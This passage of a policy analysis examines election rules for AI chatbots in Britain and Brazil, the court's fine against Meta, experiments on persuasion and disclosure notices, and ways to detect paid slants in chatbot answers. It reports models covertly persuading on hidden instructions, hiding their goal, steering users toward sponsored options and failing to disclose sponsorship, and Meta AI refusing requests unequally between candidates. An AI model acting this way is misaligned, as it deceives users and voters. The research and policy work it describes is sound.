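Britain's list of speakers is most useful for campaign chatbots. Unlike the EU regulation's labelling rule, it covers a chatbot that a party runs itself, so the party would need an imprint on the bot's election material even if it had paid no one. The British rules exclude telephone calls, so they would not cover a bot that rang voters and argued with them.

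### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, known by its Portuguese initials TSE, judges election cases and also writes the detailed rules for each election. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which the judges adopted unanimously on 2 March, added a rule for companies that offer AI systems. Even at a user's request, they may not:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or coalitions;
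- give opinions, state an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, "directly or indirectly", including in automated answers.

Two other clauses ban sexual images of candidates and election advertising that amounts to political violence against women. Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the rule, said the ban on recommendations was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide to vote.

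The rule doesn't mention payment, advertisements or intent. Because it covers candidates and parties, it probably wouldn't apply to the city's vote on rent control. But if a candidate had promised a rent cap, an answer slanted against her plan could count as indirectly disfavouring her. It wouldn't matter whether landlords had paid for the slant, the chatbot's owner disliked her, or the model had picked up the slant from articles the landlords had planted.

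Brazil also allows only candidates, parties and their alliances to pay to promote election content online, and nobody may pay people to post it on their own accounts. California instead requires a notice on such paid posts.

| Route, in a race between candidates | Britain | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent ad | Imprint naming the landlords | Landlords may not buy it |
| Paid steering | Arguably an imprint | Operator may not give the answer if it favours or disfavours a candidate |
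| Source seeding | Imprint on the original page, if it is a paid ad or comes from a listed campaigner | Same ban on the answer |
| Owner steering | None, unless the owner is a listed campaigner | Same ban on the answer |
| Campaign chatbot | Imprint if a party, candidate or registered campaigner runs it | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because a campaign that offers its own chatbot might count as an AI provider, and its chatbot would recommend its own candidate. But other Brazilian rules target only campaign chatbots that aren't identified as such, which suggests that identified ones are legal.

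### Plans, and tests that stay private

In an order of 27 July, the TSE (2026) required online services with more than five million monthly users in Brazil to submit a compliance plan by 16 August. AI providers had to describe their safeguards against giving opinions or voting advice and state how often they tested whether users could get around them. Companies may not simply declare that they comply, and the court can order a technical audit.

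The order can also apply to companies like OpenAI, which sells ads in Brazil but forbids political ones. If the court finds paid election content on a service whose policies prohibit it, the service has the duties of a seller of election ads unless it can show that it had already taken documented steps to keep such content out.

The penalties for not filing a plan are mild for a company that doesn't want to carry paid election content. The court publishes its name, can demand the missing information directly and bars it from the registration required to carry that content.

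Mendes (2026), in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*, reports that eleven platforms filed plans that mentioned ways to avoid recommending a vote. The public can see a description of each safeguard and an overall measure of its results, but only designated court staff can see detailed test results. Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argued in August that Brazil lacked public tests of whether chatbots obeyed the rule.

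### What the chatbots did

Outside researchers had run their own tests, with discouraging results. *Boca de IA* (2026), from ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, put the same questions to seven chatbots in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May. The questions included whom to vote for and which candidate was best on crime, health or the economy. The researchers used a new free account for each chatbot and a new conversation for each question.

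The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to 78%. Meta AI went from 0% to 100%, Claude from 17% to 55% and ChatGPT from 82% to 91%. DeepSeek fell from 73% to 36%, and Grok from 100% to 82%.

These figures overstate how often chatbots gave voting advice. ITS Rio counted any ranking as a breach, whatever its basis, because no settled case law defined "ranking". Asked for the best presidential candidate, Claude declined to recommend anyone and then summarised the polls, which could count as a ranking. The May scores also look like fractions of eleven, so one answer could move a chatbot's score by nine points. The companies could also have argued in their defence that nobody was formally a candidate yet.

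Even listing candidates in poll order can favour some of them. Perplexity's answer included odds from Polymarket, a betting site, that put Senator Flávio Bolsonaro ahead of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, while most of the polls it listed had Lula ahead, so the order depended on the source. Candidates with little support in the polls rarely appeared.

Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, describes a test by the campaign group Ekō in late June. Its researchers invented a right-wing voter, a progressive voter and one with no stated views, and asked four chatbots 25 questions as each of them. Some answers recommended candidates, and some changed with the voter's politics. Meta AI's answers were wrong or partly wrong 24% of the time, compared with 12% for ChatGPT and Grok and 8% for Gemini.

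Both tests ended before the compliance plans were due, so they can't show whether the plans worked. By early September electoral prosecutors had opened an inquiry into whether AI companies were breaking the rules and had asked the court for information from its meetings with the companies, according to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*.

### The order against Meta

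The campaign's main court case on AI concerned unequal treatment rather than voting advice. Lula's coalition complained that Meta was restricting posts by the coalition and its supporters. In October, Panho (2026) reported in *TSE ordena que Meta trate de forma igual campanhas* that the court had ordered Meta to treat campaigns equally and that Meta's AI had been refusing to make montages of Lula.

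According to Meta's own figures, reported in the TSE's judgment in *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, its AI tool refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other before Meta made corrections. The court had ordered Meta to apply identical criteria to both candidates, and found that it had only partly complied.

In November the judges fined Meta 7.5 million reais, charging 500,000 a day for three days and a million a day for six. Emerenciano (2026) reports in *TSE condena Meta a pagar R$ 7,5 milhões por falhas eleitorais* that the decision was unanimous. The judges fined Meta for late and incomplete compliance with the court's orders as a whole, most of which did not concern AI, and for supplying information in a foreign language, in aggregate form or as generic statements.

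This is the closest any court has come to a case of owner steering, but the judges didn't find that Meta meant to help anybody. The fast procedure for election complaints doesn't allow expert evidence, and proving intent would have required much more. The court based its orders on platforms' general duty to protect election integrity, not on the ban on recommendations, so it didn't decide how much slant the ban allows.

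The Meta case was also unusually easy to measure, because each request was either refused or not, the runoff had two candidates, and Meta could count the requests. There is no similar count when a chatbot answers every question about both candidates but dwells on the costs of one candidate's housing plan.

### Choosing a trigger

Regulators can apply a rule about speakers without tracing any money, since parties, candidates and registered campaigners are already on public lists. Such a rule also stops nobody from speaking, although small groups lose their anonymity if legislators extend it to them, as Scotland has. But adding chatbot operators to Britain's list would achieve little. If OpenAI slanted an answer for its own reasons, the imprint would name OpenAI without telling the renter that the answer is slanted. She already knows whose chatbot she is using.

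Brazil's rule can reach that slant, but it also prevents chatbots from giving help that voters may want. If a renter explains her priorities and asks which candidate comes closest, a chatbot may not recommend one, even if its answer would be careful and honest. An American court would probably strike down such a rule because it restricts speech based on its political content.

Blocking election questions is the safest way for AI providers to comply, but it is also the least useful to voters. Meta AI did this in ITS Rio's March test, so it ranked no candidates. The court launched its own AI assistant in September, but Agência Brasil's *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações das eleições* (2026) describes a tool for questions about voting procedures, poll workers and election rules. It isn't designed to answer questions about candidates' positions, such as which of them want to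 cap rents.

The order against Meta suggests a narrower rule that would let chatbots discuss and compare candidates as long as they applied the same criteria to each. This would still cover steering by a chatbot's owner, and voters would lose much less information. To enforce it, regulators would need the operator's records or large-scale tests, and they would have to decide what equal treatment means when one candidate's housing plan is worse.

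## Experiments on whether disclosure weakens AI persuasion

Apart from Brazil's ban, the laws covered so far mostly rely on notices. Legislators assume that people who know what is behind an argument will weigh it differently. In 2026 several teams tested this assumption on people talking to a persuasive chatbot, and the results depended heavily on what the notice said. Another team found that covert persuasion moves people much less in everyday chatbot use than in short experiments, which affects how much harm a disclosure law could prevent.

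### Why a conversation persuades

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much chatbots can change people's opinions. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, most of which were instructed to persuade them. A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message from the same model, or about 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with about 7. For one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

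The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points, and telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or moral appeals. Giving the model personal details about the user increased the shift by less than one point. The EU's limits on using personal data in political advertising therefore address one of the weaker sources of a chatbot's influence.

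Persuasive models also made more mistakes. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A notice naming the landlords' association wouldn't correct a false figure about empty flats, though it might prompt the renter to check it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the share of people who donated to charity was 6 percentage points higher when a chatbot tried to persuade them than when expert human persuaders did.

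### Saying that it is an AI, and saying what it wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in July 2026, days before the EU's AI Act began to require chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI. They recruited 1,500 British adults and assigned each one a policy, such as a flat tax. Everyone rated the policy, talked to a chatbot that a campaign had supposedly sent, and rated the policy again. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the policy with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

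The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice varied:

- One group saw no notice.
- Another saw an identity disclosure, a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the conversation partner was a chatbot and not a person. A banner repeated the message throughout the chat.
- The remaining group saw the same card with an *intent disclosure*, a notice telling people that a system is trying to persuade them, of what, and on what instructions. It began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the policy, and quoted the instructions, including the order to hide the goal.

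Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice and 13.1 points with the AI label, but only 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The finding that the AI label did not weaken persuasion is well supported, because the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. They learned little from it, though, because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% wrongly remembered one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern for written messages. Policy messages moved readers by 9.74 points on average, and labelling the author as an AI made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label.

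The intent disclosure reduced estimated persuasion on all 60 policies in the experiment. People who saw it argued back more in their heads and rated the chatbot as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A landlords' association that ran a "Rent Facts" assistant would therefore have good reason not to publish the assistant's instructions unless the law required it.

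The intent disclosure combined several facts, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The line about hiding the goal may account for much of the effect, because it makes the campaign look dishonest. If a law required campaigns to publish their instructions, they would delete that line, and the notice might then have less effect. Participants also had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, and the researchers were paying them to go on to the chat. In a real campaign, some people would skip the card and others would leave before the chat.

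### A general warning

A much simpler notice may work nearly as well. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans talked to chatbots that argued mostly against their existing views. One of the two studies was about whether to allow denser housing, a topic close to the rent-control example. Before the chat, some participants read a short warning that AI models can have motives beyond providing accurate information, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning didn't identify who was behind this particular chatbot or what its goal was.

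The general warning reduced the shift in people's views by about 46%. In the study on other political topics, a more specific warning also told some people which side the chatbot would argue, but this made no significant difference. The estimated reductions were 3.2 points for the general warning and 3.5 for the specific one. Each estimate could be off by more than three points, so the study doesn't show that the two warnings are equally effective.

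If a general warning is enough, the law could be much simpler, because an operator could show one without tracing any payments. But in these studies the warning was always true. On a real chatbot, it would appear above recipes and tax answers as well as paid answers about rent control, and users would probably stop reading it.

A warning that people keep reading could also make them doubt good information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) used a chatbot to correct people's mistaken beliefs, after telling some of them that ChatGPT was biased towards the opposing party. The warning reduced the corrections' effect by 28%. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they measured it straight after a single conversation. A notice that appears only on answers somebody has paid to influence avoids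 most of this problem, which is a good reason to tie the disclosure duty to payment.

### "Sponsored" labels in a bookshop

Labels did less well in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They randomly marked one in five displayed books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average. A reader choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

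| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot that listed the sponsored book first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning beforehand | 55.5% | 39.9% |
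| Chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, which was similar across five leading models. The subtle version, which is the closest to paid steering, was less effective than the open sales pitch. Even so, shoppers chose sponsored books almost twice as often as on the search page, and only about one in seven noticed any bias.

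The labels and the warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which isn't statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so it doesn't prove that labels are useless. The researchers also tested the unlabelled chatbot in January and the labelled one in February, so some of the difference could come from differences between the two groups of shoppers. But instructions to persuade had added about 34 points compared with the neutral chatbot, and halving that effect would have taken a fall of about 17 points, which is outside the range. The "Sponsored" label therefore probably did less than the notices in the political experiments.

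The chatbots' technique helps to explain why. They wrote about 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. But the best predictors of a sale were ways of making the other books less appealing, such as adding caveats or describing them flatly. Much of the persuasion was therefore in text that the sponsorship label did not cover.

The landlords' answer works the same way, giving the tenants' side only half a sentence. A label on only the landlords' points would leave that half-sentence unmarked, so the label has to cover the whole answer.

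Some of the chatbots even presented the sponsorship label as a sign of quality. An operator that has to disclose a payment should therefore display fixed text instead of letting the model word the notice.

### Why the notices had different effects

The most obvious difference is in what people learned. The label "AI-generated" told them something they already knew. "Sponsored" told them that somebody wanted to sell the book, but not that the chatbot was playing down the alternatives. The notices that worked told people that the chatbot might be giving them only one side. When Salvi and colleagues explained the whole scheme to their participants afterwards, the share who wanted to keep their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among those who had already seen the labels, so the labels evidently hadn't given them the same information.

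People also have less reason to resist a book recommendation than a political argument. All the books came from lists of readers' favourites, so a shopper who followed the chatbot's advice lost very little, whereas a renter who is talked out of supporting rent control may pay higher rent. The experiments measured different things, too. A 100-point scale registers a small loss of conviction, but a label could make many shoppers slightly more sceptical without changing which book they bought.

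Familiarity probably matters too. People see "Sponsored" on search pages every day and have learned to scroll past it, but a card quoting a chatbot's secret instructions is still new to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect may weaken as people get used to such cards, and nobody in these experiments saw the same notice week after week. If every campaign chatbot had to show one, the effect would probably be smaller than the halving Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured.

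None of these experiments tested the notice that most disclosure laws require, which names the payer. A renter who reads "Paid for by the landlords' association" learns less than she would from the full intent disclosure, which mentioned the chatbot's instructions, but more than she would from "Sponsored", because she can guess what landlords want. The result on perceived party bias suggests that people discount a source they think is on the other side, so a payer's name may well have some effect, but probably a smaller one on homeowners who trust landlords.

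### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Researchers arranged the conversations that all these people took part in. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant similar to ChatGPT, with web search and voice features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

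For the next eight weeks, some participants had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. The assistant could raise the subject at most once in a conversation, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other participants had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

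Eight weeks of covert arguments moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure, the covert arguments shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Part of the explanation is that the argument rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it. After five weeks only a third of them had, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page to create more openings. Exposure in ordinary use would probably be even lower.

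But rarity isn't the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did get the argument was only 0.068. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

People who used the covertly steered assistant were also somewhat more likely to rate it as biased and as trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, about 0.12 standard deviations, but an operator with hundreds of millions of users might not accept them for a $50,000 contract.

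### Where a paid answer about rent control falls

Velez and colleagues' assistant had to find a reason to bring up basic income in this experiment, whereas the landlords' chatbot only has to wait for a renter to ask what rent control does. Its whole answer is then about the subject the landlords paid for.

A smaller test by the same team comes closer to this. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with an assistant. Some got an assistant with secret instructions to present social media as good for mental health, and others got one that gave a balanced account. The secret instructions also told the assistant to search the web for evidence of benefits, much as an operator might favour the landlords' pages. The slanted assistant moved views by about 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, which is about half the effect of the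 open conversation about basic income and five times the effect of the covert arguments.

The researchers didn't preregister this test, and they chose the topic for the participants. But it does compare a slanted answer with a balanced one, which is the comparison that matters to the renter. The effect fell to about 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine weeks, so a slant in the last weeks before a vote would matter most.

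There may be little persuasive effect to disclose unless someone has deliberately instructed the model. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that steered models moved voters by 3.5 percentage points on average, but detected no effect when the same models were not steered. This supports laws triggered by a deal or an instruction over laws that try to police every bias a model picked up in training.

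### What this means for disclosure law

Campaign chatbots deserve more attention than they get if open persuasion is strong and covert persuasion is weak. Neither the EU regulation nor US federal law requires a campaign to reveal its chatbot's instructions. In the experiments, this type of chatbot had the largest effects, and disclosing its intent to persuade roughly halved them. A duty to reveal the instructions would also be easy to apply, since the campaign wrote them and knows that every conversation is meant to persuade.

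The main argument against making this a priority is that few people may want to talk to a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues considered this the most important limit on their results, because they paid participants. A renter can also guess that an assistant on the "no" campaign's website is against rent control. The notice would be most useful when the chatbot texts people, or has a neutral name and a website that doesn't mention the landlords.

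The case for disclosing covert steering rests less on the size of its effect than on voters' right to know who is speaking to them. Velez and colleagues point out that the effect they found, 0.034, is comparable to the effect of campaign advertisements on how people rate candidates. Legislators require disclaimers on those ads because voters have that right even if few change their minds. By the same reasoning, a paid answer should name the landlords behind it even if its effect is small, though the small effect does strengthen the case for keeping the duty narrow.

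### Close votes and millions of users

A one-point shift could still decide a referendum. If 15,000 voters in the city use the steered chatbot and 1% of them switch from "yes" to "no", the margin changes by 300 votes, because each of those 150 people takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. The landlords would have paid about $333 for each switched vote.

The real number could be very different. The estimate from the basic income question ranges from 1.6 points away from the intended position to 3.7 points toward it, so covert steering might switch as many as 550 voters, or none. Velez and colleagues' assistant also argued against each person's existing view, while the landlords' chatbot would give everyone the same slant, including people who already oppose rent control, so it could not switch their votes.

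In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions, and signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A "Rent Facts" assistant might therefore win by getting homeowners to the polls without changing anyone's mind. The experiments on notices measured opinions or book choices, so they can't show whether a notice would reduce the turnout such an assistant produces.

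An experiment with a few thousand people also can't reproduce the effects of an operator steering millions. Political conversations are rare, but at that scale there are many of them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, or roughly 5,100 per million. In a real campaign, people would repeat what the chatbot told them to friends who had never used it, opponents might pay for a slant of their own, and a journalist might expose the deal. Some of these would increase the effect and others would cancel it.

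The covert experiment also tested only one form of steering, a line of hidden instructions about a policy that wasn't on the ballot. Velez and colleagues didn't train the model to be more persuasive, and they note that biased sources might have a larger effect than their instructions. Source seeding, which consultants already sell to campaigns, is therefore the route with the least evidence about how many people it persuades.

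## Finding sponsorship that nobody has disclosed

The researchers who tested notices could write truthful ones because they knew what they had told their chatbots to do. A renter gets no notice if an operator takes the landlords' $50,000 and keeps quiet, and most shoppers in the bookshop experiment didn't detect the steering on their own. Enforcing a disclosure law therefore requires proof that money changed the answer, and the answer itself rarely provides it. Asking the chatbot the same question thousands of times can show that its answers have shifted, but finding out why usually takes documents.

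### Reading the answer

Software is good at finding ads blended into AI answers when the ads promote products. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) used 44,727 answers to mostly commercial queries. Language models had inserted ads into about a third of the answers. The researchers trained seven detectors on most of these answers. To imitate advertisers trying to evade the detectors, they then had older and newer models write the same ads in four new styles, which combined open or covert promotion with emotional or factual appeals.

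| Detector | Ads caught, familiar style | Ads caught, hardest new style |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, which judges each word in the context of the answer | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Small model that compares pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Simple classifier that checks which words appear | 91.4% | 43.0% |

Covert ads were harder to catch than open ones, and factual ads were usually harder than emotional ones. The landlords would also want a covert, factual style. Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *TeamCMU at Touché*, that a simple classifier scored about 98% on easy test ads but failed on subtler ones.

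It would be hard to prove a breach with even the best detector, because paid answers are probably rare. The detector wrongly flagged about ten of the 4,316 answers without ads. If one answer in a thousand were paid for, then out of 100,000 answers it would catch about 99 of the 100 paid ones but also flag more than 200 without ads, so about two flags in three would be wrong. A regulator could use the flags to decide what to investigate, but not as grounds for a fine.

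The landlords' answer would be even harder to detect. Heineking and colleagues instructed the models to name the product in covert ads, and the models inserted every ad after the answer was finished. An answer that leads with housing supply need not name anybody. Methods such as *AdSteer* influence the wording while the model is writing, so there may be no separate ad to find. Heineking and colleagues leave that case to future work. A detector could learn to recognise answers that emphasise supply, but many economists would write the same answer without being paid.

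### Asking the same question 1,560 times

A regulator can also compare large numbers of answers. Suppose a chatbot used to recommend a "no" vote in 50% of its answers, and a journalist suspects that a payment has raised the rate to 55%. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the change if it is real. In the standard formula, these correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

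answers per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

The regulator therefore needs about 1,560 answers from before the suspected deal and 1,560 from after it. Larger slants can be detected with far fewer answers. If a payment raised the share of answers that lead with supply from 40% to 64%, about 65 answers from each period would be enough. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52% would take about 9,800 from each period.

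Software can collect 3,120 answers quickly, but nobody can collect the "before" group once the deal has started. A regulator would have to begin sampling answers about a ballot measure months before the vote, or compare the city with a similar one that isn't voting. Sampling every measure also produces false alarms. If nobody had paid to influence answers on any of 100 measures, about five would still show a "significant" change by chance.

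The 1,560 figure is also a minimum, because the formula assumes that the answers are independent. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026), a paper on surveys of simulated shoppers, reports that standard significance tests produce too many false positives when a model's answers are correlated. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol from researchers affiliated with a company that sells a product based on it, calculates sample sizes by simulation because answers vary more than simple formulas assume.

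The wording of the question also affects the answer. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked OpenAI and Anthropic models for product recommendations. Two answers to an identically worded question shared 50% to 61% of the brands named in either one. After a cosmetic change to the question, such as "top" for "best", the overlap fell to 29%. An auditor who worded the question differently after the deal might mistake the effect of the new wording for the effect of money.

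Auditors also have to test the product that people use. Many researchers send their questions through an API, a company's connection for software developers, because it is easier to control. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT's website and its API moments apart. On average, the two had only 12% of their displayed source websites in common. For Gemini the figure was 14.8%. An operator could apply a paid instruction only on its consumer site, where an audit through the API would miss it.

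Someone must also decide which answers count as slanted, and the result can depend on who decides. Researchers often use another language model for this. In *Just Ask for a Table*, three models marked the same 1,000 replies and counted 47%, 65% and 71% of them as recommending the sponsored flight. They disagreed even more on matters of interpretation. One found that replies concealed the sponsorship in 5% of cases, while the other two found it in about a third. Whether an answer is unfair to tenants is also a matter of interpretation. A regulator could use one model to mark both groups of answers, but the operator's lawyers would present results from a different one.

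### Why a shift doesn't prove a payment

Even if the regulator does all this well and proves that the chatbot's answers turned against rent control in September, the operator can still offer several innocent explanations.

The chatbot may have found different web pages. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same question and finds that the odds of a chatbot recommending a brand were about 15 times higher on GPT, and 30 times higher on Gemini, when it had retrieved the brand's own website. The comparison is observational, so another change between runs could explain part of the gap. If the chatbot started retrieving the landlords' articles, its answers could shift sharply without the operator receiving any money. A newspaper's investigation into empty flats could have the same effect.

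Operators also update their models, often without changing the name. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated an earlier experiment and found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared with about 71% implied by the original results. The paper's simplest explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

A model's training can also lead it to favour one side. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) examines 19,200 chatbot answers to shopping questions in Italy. The chatbots cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. They also favoured popular brands with web search switched off, so the preference was already in the models. In a separate experiment, replacing the real brand on a product page with an invented one lowered the page's ranking, even though the facts stayed the same. A landlords'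 association that has been in the news for decades may have the same advantage over a new tenants' union.

As Camargo proved, systems with different internals can produce identical answers, so collecting more answers won't settle whether they were sponsored. A sudden change in answers on one topic, in one city, the week after a payment would be much stronger evidence than a gradual drift, but the regulator has to learn about the payment first.

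An investigator with access to the system can run a cleaner test. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) simulated a travel agent's chatbot and its users. Each simulated traveller considered the same offer twice, once with a message from a model given information about commissions and once with a plain list of facts. The model's message raised acceptances by 7.69 percentage points, a net 11 in 143 pairs (p = 0.003). Because nothing else differed within each pair, 143 pairs were enough to detect the effect. We can infer little about real customers from the size of the effect, since the travellers were simulated and Liu chose cases in which they were close to undecided. But a regulator could use the same method, asking the landlords' chatbot about rent control once with the instruction to lead with supply and once without it.

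### Ads that outsiders can trace

Outsiders have found undisclosed paid content without a subpoena in one part of the market, the tool servers that AI agents use. Pouryousef and colleagues collected 6,499 ads from these servers, and 42.2% carried no disclosure.

The researchers could identify unlabelled ads because payment often leaves a mark in the link, such as a code that identifies who earns the shop's commission. The people who ran the tools had inserted at least 54% of the distinct ads. For another 42%, the researchers couldn't tell who had inserted them. Nearly two thirds of the links hid their destination, mostly behind a redirect on the tool's own website. EasyList, a list that ad blockers use to recognise advertising, matched only 4.5% of them.

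The servers chose ads to suit the question, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same whether the user was shopping or just asking. The true number of ads is probably higher, since nearly 160,000 servers required a login and the researchers tested each open one with only a few questions. They also didn't verify any payments or trace the ads to the user's screen, so nobody knows how many labels remain in the final answer.

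A paid argument about rent control earns no commission per click and needs no link. If landlords paid a tool's owner to return their articles first, these methods would not detect it.

### Models that do what the sponsor wants

An operator doesn't need sophisticated technology to favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to suggest, not order, that 23 models favour the more expensive sponsored flight. Eighteen of them recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. All of these models now have successors, which may behave differently.

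Investigators can't rely on the models to disclose sponsorship. GPT-5.1 failed 89% of the time to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 98% of the time. So a chatbot's statement that nobody paid for its answer is poor evidence, even if the operator never told it to lie.

Models may also recommend sponsored options to some users more than others. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to 74% of users who seemed well off but only 27% of those who seemed poorer. An auditor who always posed as a struggling tenant could miss steering that homeowners see.

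The ease of steering helps investigators in one respect. If a sentence in the system prompt is enough to steer the answers, the operator will probably use one, and somebody has to write and save that sentence, which leaves a record investigators can look for.

### Who can demand the documents

A contract naming the landlords, together with an instruction to lead with housing supply, would be stronger evidence of sponsorship than any number of test answers. Several authorities could obtain such documents, though most could act only in certain kinds of cases.

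| Who can ask | What they can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Needs a commercial deception, such as a false promise that answers aren't for sale |
| Federal Election Commission | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Four votes, and only federal elections |
| Anyone, under Washington State's law | The buyer's name, the price and the nature of the service, within two business days | Only from sellers of political advertising |
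| US Justice Department, under the foreign agents law | Contracts, payments and the material itself | Only work for foreign clients |
| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | Internal data, explanations of algorithms, inspections | Only the largest services |
| EU national authorities and journalists, under the political advertising regulation | A provider's records of an ad and its price | The provider has up to a month to answer a journalist |
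| UK Electoral Commission | Documents and explanations, once it reasonably suspects an offence | Imprint rules cover only paid ads and listed campaigners |
| Brazil's electoral court | Compliance plans and a technical audit | Only elections between candidates |

State attorneys general can also use their consumer protection powers, and New York has already subpoenaed OpenAI's advertising records. In most American cities, these powers may be the most practical way to investigate a sponsorship deal over a ballot measure. The Magaziner bill's registry would make such investigations easier, since an investigator could ask for one file instead of searching a company's email.

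The European Commission's powers under the Digital Services Act suit this problem best because they don't depend on finding an advertisement first. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, ChatGPT's designation also subjects it to independent audits. An auditor could read the system prompts and ranking rules that applied in the weeks before a referendum, if OpenAI had kept them.

Operators don't have to keep records of their systems' settings in any particular form. Camargo proposes a signed, tamper-evident log of every change to the model, its instructions and its word-probability rules. A regulator could then check whether the instructions about housing changed the day after the landlords' money arrived. He cautions that such a log would prove which settings were running, but not whether they were fair.

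Most subpoenas start with a suspicion, and the most likely source of that suspicion is an employee. Regulators can't force employees to come forward, but several would probably know about a paid slant, since it takes a salesperson to agree to it, an engineer to carry it out and an accountant to record the payment. The European Commission runs an anonymous channel for reports about the largest online services. The test results matter most at this stage, because an unexplained jump in September gives an authority a reason to ask for the contracts signed in August.

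### What each route leaves behind

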